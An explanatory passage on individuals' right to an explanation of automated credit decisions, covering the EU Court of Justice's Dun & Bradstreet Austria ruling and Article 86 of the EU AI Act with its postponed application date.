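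A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data, in a form they could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

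By this standard, a bank would not meet its duty by sending the loan applicant its model's six weights. It would come much closer by telling her that she would have got the loan if her debt had been below 62,500 euros. A bank that used a large neural network could also find such a figure, but it would have more trouble describing the principles the network actually applied.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk system, such as a bank's assessment of their creditworthiness. They can demand that whoever used the system give a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends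 on the same classification, applicants may not be able to rely on it before then. In the meantime, they can use the court's ruling, which rests on data protection law already in force.
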